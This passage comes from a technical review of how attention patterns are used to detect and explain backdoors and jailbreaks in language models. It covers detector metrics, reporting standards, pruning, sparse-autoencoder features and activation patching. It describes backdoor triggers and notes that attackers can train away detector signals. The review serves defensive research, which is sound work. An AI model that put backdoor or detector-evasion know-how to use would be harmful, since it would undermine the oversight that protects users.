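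Real detectors show the same reversal. Kou and colleagues compared methods on a backdoor that made an agent click on the trigger wherever it appeared. One method had an AUC of 0.989 and caught 53% of the attacks at a target false alarm rate of 1%, while another had a lower AUC, 0.947, but caught 74%. In a more extreme case from Tehabsim and colleagues, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for one kind of jailbreak on Llama 3 but caught only 0.2% of those prompts at a target of 5%.

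Reporting results at a single operating point can also mislead. For the same kind of jailbreak on Llama 2, MTK's detection rate jumped from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Reporting detection rates at several low false positive rates, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, would reveal a jump like this.

### What a paper should report

A reader who wants to know how a detector would work in practice needs the following:

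- The number and source of the clean inputs behind the cut-off, and whether any attacks helped to choose the settings.
- The false positive rate on separate clean inputs, with a confidence interval, for each kind of text or image. Flagged inputs count as false positives even if the defence repairs them and the final label is right.
- The detection rate for each attack at stated low false positive rates, with the AUC as a supplement.
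- The number of heads, layers, tokens or candidate triggers tested per input or model, and the correction for testing so many.
- The precision at a realistic share of poisoned inputs, or the figures needed to calculate it.
- The variation between repeated runs with different clean sets and random seeds.

Tehabsim and colleagues show why repeated runs matter. They ran MTK with about 50 random seeds per model. The seeds in MTK's published settings ranked first by average AUC for three of the four models and second for the other. On Mistral, MTK's detection rate for one kind of jailbreak ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the seed.

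For backdoors, a paper should also report the alarm rate on a clean model that receives the trigger. Kou and colleagues included this control, along with backdoored models that received another attack's trigger. When the agent ignored the trigger, the alarm rate mostly stayed near 1%. One model had been trained to click on an icon that also appeared in the other attack's trigger. It clicked on that icon in 90% of the steps, and the detector raised the alarm almost as often.

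## Whether an unusual map explains the output

A detector can have a well-placed cut-off and few false alarms even if the attention it measures does not help produce the attacker's output. The weakest claim about an anomaly is that attention differs when the input is poisoned. A stronger claim is that the difference predicts the attacker's output, and the strongest is that it causes that output.

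An unusual attention map on a poisoned input may not explain the output. The trigger could change the attention in one head but affect the output through others, which would make the unusual map a side effect. This is easy to overlook in backdoor experiments, because the researchers inserted the trigger themselves and know that it changed the answer. That knowledge is why *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses backdoors to test methods of explaining predictions.

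### From a difference to a cause

The argument that an attention anomaly causes the output needs four premises:

1. The trigger changes attention more than a harmless insertion does, and more in the backdoored model than in a clean one.
2. Attention changes when the backdoor works and stays normal when it fails.
3. The new weights substantially change what the head adds to the tokens' vectors.
4. If one restored the normal weights and left everything else alone, the attacker's output would become less likely.

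Word triggers in BERT satisfy the first premise, but other backdoors may not. For example, Subramanya and colleagues' attack on image models left every attention head unchanged. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* that different attacks affect different components of the same kind of model.

The second premise is hard to test because effective backdoors seldom fail. The attacks on Lyu and colleagues' BERT models worked 97–100% of the time, so there are almost no failures to compare with the successes. Damaging the trigger can produce some failures. In the Mistral-7B experiment, the trigger without its opening bar never activated the backdoor, yet it had the same average attention score as the intact trigger. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports a similar result for jailbreaks. Coarse attention statistics did not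 explain when the model complied, although removing selected heads made it comply less.

The last two premises concern what happens after the softmax. *Backdoor Attacks in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (Wang and Arora, 2025) analyses in theory how a backdoor can exploit the way attention selects tokens, so the causal claim can be true. Testing whether it is true of a particular backdoor requires changing something inside the model.

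### Removing the drifting heads

Lyu and colleagues tried this by pruning, or switching off, the heads whose focus drifted to the trigger. The table shows how many percentage points pruning added to the models' accuracy on poisoned reviews.

| Drifting heads removed | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that had focused on an opinion word | 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Those that had focused on a separator | 22.3 | 15.0 | 21.6 | 16.5 |
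| Those that had focused on another word | 6.0 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| All drifting heads | 30.8 | 23.2 | 32.0 | 21.7 |

Most of the gain came from separator heads, which surprised them, since they had expected heads that read opinion words to matter most in judging reviews. They suggest that separator heads had the larger effect because there were more of them. That is only part of the answer. On IMDB, an average of 13.9 separator heads drifted, which is a gain of 1.6 points per head, compared with 0.4 points for each of the 4.9 opinion-word heads. (These are rough figures, because the effects of heads removed together need not add up.)

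Pruning raised accuracy on poisoned reviews from 0–3% to only 22–34%, so the backdoor mostly survived. The task has two labels, so a model damaged badly enough to guess at random would get 50% right. General damage could therefore explain some or all of the gain. Pruning the same number of randomly chosen heads, or measuring the pruned models' accuracy on clean reviews, would help show how much, but Lyu and colleagues report neither.

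The pruning set the chosen heads' attention weights to zero, but it also zeroed the part of the skip connection that goes with each head. A skip connection adds the output of a layer's heads to the vector a token already has, so information from earlier layers can bypass the heads. Zeroing part of it erased part of every token's vector, whatever that part contained. The experiment therefore shows that something passing through the pruned heads or their parts of the skip connection contributes to the backdoor, but it can't show that the unusual attention weights do.

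### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were debating whether attention explains a model's predictions before anyone used attention to study backdoors. Jain and Wallace studied classifiers and question-answering models with a single attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word in both directions. They reasoned that if attention explained the predictions, the attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

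Neither was generally true. The average rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The researchers could also often find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one hostile film review, the model's attention was on "waste", but it predicted a negative review with the same confidence when they moved the attention to words such as "was".

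Detecting diabetes from hospital records was an exception. Changing the attention did change the model's positive predictions, probably because a few words almost determine the diagnosis. A backdoor trigger also determines the output, so the general result is weaker evidence against attention as an explanation in backdoored models than it first appears.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that weights can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only possible one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, independently of the part of the network that computes them, and so had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. For two news datasets, models with perfectly even attention did almost as well as models with learned attention (F1 scores of 0.960 and 0.964 on one of them),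 so changing the weights there tests very little.

They then trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but the differences were less extreme. They also used the weights to guide a simpler model that processed each word separately. On IMDb, this model had an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights, so the original weights did contain information about which words matter. On a dataset about anaemia, the two sets of weights did equally well.

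Later work didn't settle the matter, partly because people meant different things by "explanation". *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) tested whether attention helps people understand a model and concluded that it doesn't, but attention weights could drive an output without helping anyone understand it. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites work arguing that whether attention explains an output depends heavily on the task. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists attempts to improve attention as an explanation, including one that accounts for the size of the vectors being averaged.

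### Small value vectors

That correction comes from Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. A head's output for token i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after the head's final transformation. The attention weight is only one of the two factors. They therefore measure a token's contribution by the length of the product, ‖Aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖. Here is the calculation for the row for "great" with the trigger present, using invented lengths:

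| | cf | the | film | was | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Length of f(x) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Contribution | 0.07 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.60 |

"Great" contributes more than eight times as much as "cf" but has less than a quarter of the attention, so an attention map would highlight the wrong token.

The trigger could still matter by taking attention away from other words. Without "cf", the weight on "great" was 0.60 and its contribution was 2.4. The trigger cut that contribution by three quarters, which might be enough to keep the reviewer's opinion from reaching later layers. Value-norm weighting measures what a token adds but not what it displaces, so one should also compare the head's whole output with and without the trigger.

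In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator token's weight and the length of its vector correlated at −0.69. Large weights on separators therefore add little to a head's output. This may help explain the pruning results, because a separator head that added almost nothing starts to add a lot when its attention drifts to a trigger with a longer vector. Measuring the vector lengths in the drifting heads would test this explanation.

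They also found that rarer words have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75) but receive hardly any more attention (0.06). A rare string such as "cf" could therefore make a large contribution even in a clean model, which is another reason to choose a harmless insertion that is equally rare.

The length of a contribution's vector doesn't show whether it affects the answer. The vector for "film" could be long but point in a direction that has no effect on later layers. Multiplying each contribution by the gradient of the output corrects for this, and X-GRAAD's gradient term serves a similar purpose. But gradients describe only the effect of small changes. When a model gives a label a probability of 99.9%, the slope of that probability is 0.001, compared with 0.25 at 50%, so a trigger that has already pushed the probability close to 100% can have a tiny gradient.

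Lyu and colleagues estimated a head's influence on the output with attention attribution, which scales the head's map up from zero to its full values, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the attention weights. In drifting heads, the trigger's average attribution was 0.05 to 0.27 in backdoored models and at most 0.02 in clean ones. Attribution is better evidence of influence than the weights alone, but it relies on scaled-down maps that the model never produces, because their rows don't sum to 1.

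### Features that detect but don't control

*LLM Forensics* separates prediction from causation more directly. It studies language-switching backdoors in Gaperon, a family of language models. Gaperon's developers planted the backdoors, with a different three-word Latin phrase as the trigger for each language. The study trained sparse autoencoders on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands.

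The study first looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or translation requests. It then removed these features to see whether the language switch stopped, and added them to prompts without a trigger to see whether the switch started.

In layer 15 of the larger model, some features identified the French trigger perfectly (an F1 score of 1.0). They occurred in the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), and in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds). Only those in the residual stream gave useful control. Adding one of them produced French 89% of the time, and removing a set of them cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%. Adding features from the attention output, including one perfect detector, produced French at most 1% of the time, and removing them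 had no effect.

This doesn't rule out a role for attention. The residual stream in layer 15 contains everything earlier layers have written, while the attention output contains only what that layer's attention adds. If earlier heads had already passed on the trigger's signal, removing a later trace of it would change nothing. The features also describe the heads' outputs, not their attention weights.

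Features can also be necessary for an output without being enough to cause it. Removing features reduced the triggered switching to German by up to 92 percentage points, but adding them to clean prompts in that layer never produced German. The study suggests that this is because the model had seen so little German in training.

### Testing an anomaly with activation patching

Activation patching replaces one part of a model's activity with the same part from another run. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, used it on the French backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. The procedure takes three runs:

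1. Run the model on the triggered input and save its internal activity.
2. Run it on a control input in which something else replaces the trigger.
3. Run the control input again, but insert the saved activity of one component.

If s is a score for the attacker's output, the component's effect is

recovery = (s(patched) − s(control)) / (s(triggered) − s(control))

To test whether an unusual attention map explains the output, we should swap only the attention weights, because a head's output also depends on its value vectors. Suppose the film-review backdoor makes the model label positive reviews negative. The score for "negative" is 5 with the trigger "cf" and −3 with the control word "truly", which has the same length and position. If we put one head's weights from the "cf" run into the "truly" run and the score rises to −1, the swap recovers 2 of the 8 points between the runs, or 25% of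 the effect. We should also do the reverse. If putting the "truly" weights into the "cf" run lowers the score only from 5 to 4, restoring that head's normal attention removes 12.5% of the effect.

The two results can differ if other heads carry the same signal, or if the head has to read the value vector of "cf" itself. Swapping the value vectors separately would distinguish these cases. As controls, we would make the same swaps in randomly chosen heads and with pairs of harmless words.

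Kulumba and colleagues patched the whole outputs of attention heads. No head in layers 3 to 6 recovered more than about 3% of the French response, and the top ten together recovered 20–25%. The MLP in the last layer recovered about 62%. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) also found that MLPs were the most important part of a backdoor. Detecting the most influential of these early heads would therefore explain very little of the output.

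Attention changed in the layers where the heads pass the trigger's signal to the last token. The last token's average attention weights on the later parts of the trigger reached 0.12, while attention to a scrambled trigger showed no such pattern. The individual heads also had almost no effect when the trigger was scrambled. But an average weight of 0.12 would hardly stand out on a map, so a head can affect the output without producing an unusual map.

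The choice of control input affects patching as much as detection. Kulumba and colleagues first replaced the trigger with random noise, which made the model write garbled text in 6 of 10 examples. At layer 3, restoring the last token's vector recovered 1% of the effect with noise as the control and 47% with common English words. Their main findings held with both controls.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* that comparing a clean model with a poisoned one, as *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns* (Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer) does, mixes the trigger's effects with other changes caused by poisoning. As controls, they used fake Latin phrases of the same length as the trigger. In three sizes of Gaperon, between three and six of the ten heads most affected by a trigger were also among the ten that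 best represent the output language in ordinary text. Because these heads also do normal work, they may not look anomalous.

They also compared removing the shared heads with removing random heads, a control missing from the pruning test. Removing the shared heads harmed the model's German predictions more, both with and without the trigger. For French, the difference was not significant in the two larger models, although patching had identified heads for French too.

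*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) replaced a single head's attention weights in a backdoored Qwen model with an even spread over all tokens. In the layers most important for the backdoor, this cut the attack's success rate by 38–60%, which is strong evidence that selective attention can matter. But the even spread could disrupt the model in other ways, because a head that usually attends to a sink would start adding an average of the whole text to every token. Weights from a run with a harmless insertion would make a fairer replacement.

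### Why repair needs a cause

Attention can be used to detect poisoned inputs as long as it reliably predicts the trigger or the output. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of backdoored models, which recognised triggered inputs 90–100% of the time from the first layer onwards. These classifiers would be just as useful for detecting poisoned inputs if the activity they read had no effect on the answer.

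Whether the anomaly causes the output affects how long a detector stays useful. If the anomaly is a side effect, an attacker can train it away and keep the backdoor. When attackers suppressed the signals behind EntropyScan and DAA-S, their attacks also became less successful. This suggests those signals have some connection to the backdoor, though the extra training goal may have weakened the attacks for other reasons.

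Explaining the output or repairing the model requires finding a cause, since changing a side effect leaves the backdoor in place. Yu and colleagues therefore chose heads by their effect on the output rather than by how unusual their attention looked. They report that removing about 3% of heads can reduce an attack's success by over 90%, but this didn't work for every backdoor. When the trigger made Llama 2 give a fixed refusal, the attack still worked 70% of the time after they removed 32 heads (about 3%).

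Even that figure was too favourable. The blog post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* repeated the experiment and got an attack success rate of 65% when it counted only the exact refusal. Many of the other answers began "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". When the post counted every refusal, the attack still worked about 99% of the time. Removing heads from a Qwen model restored some good answers, but answers to clean prompts began to get worse after only two heads were removed. A test of a repair should therefore check whether the model gives good answers both with and without the trigger.
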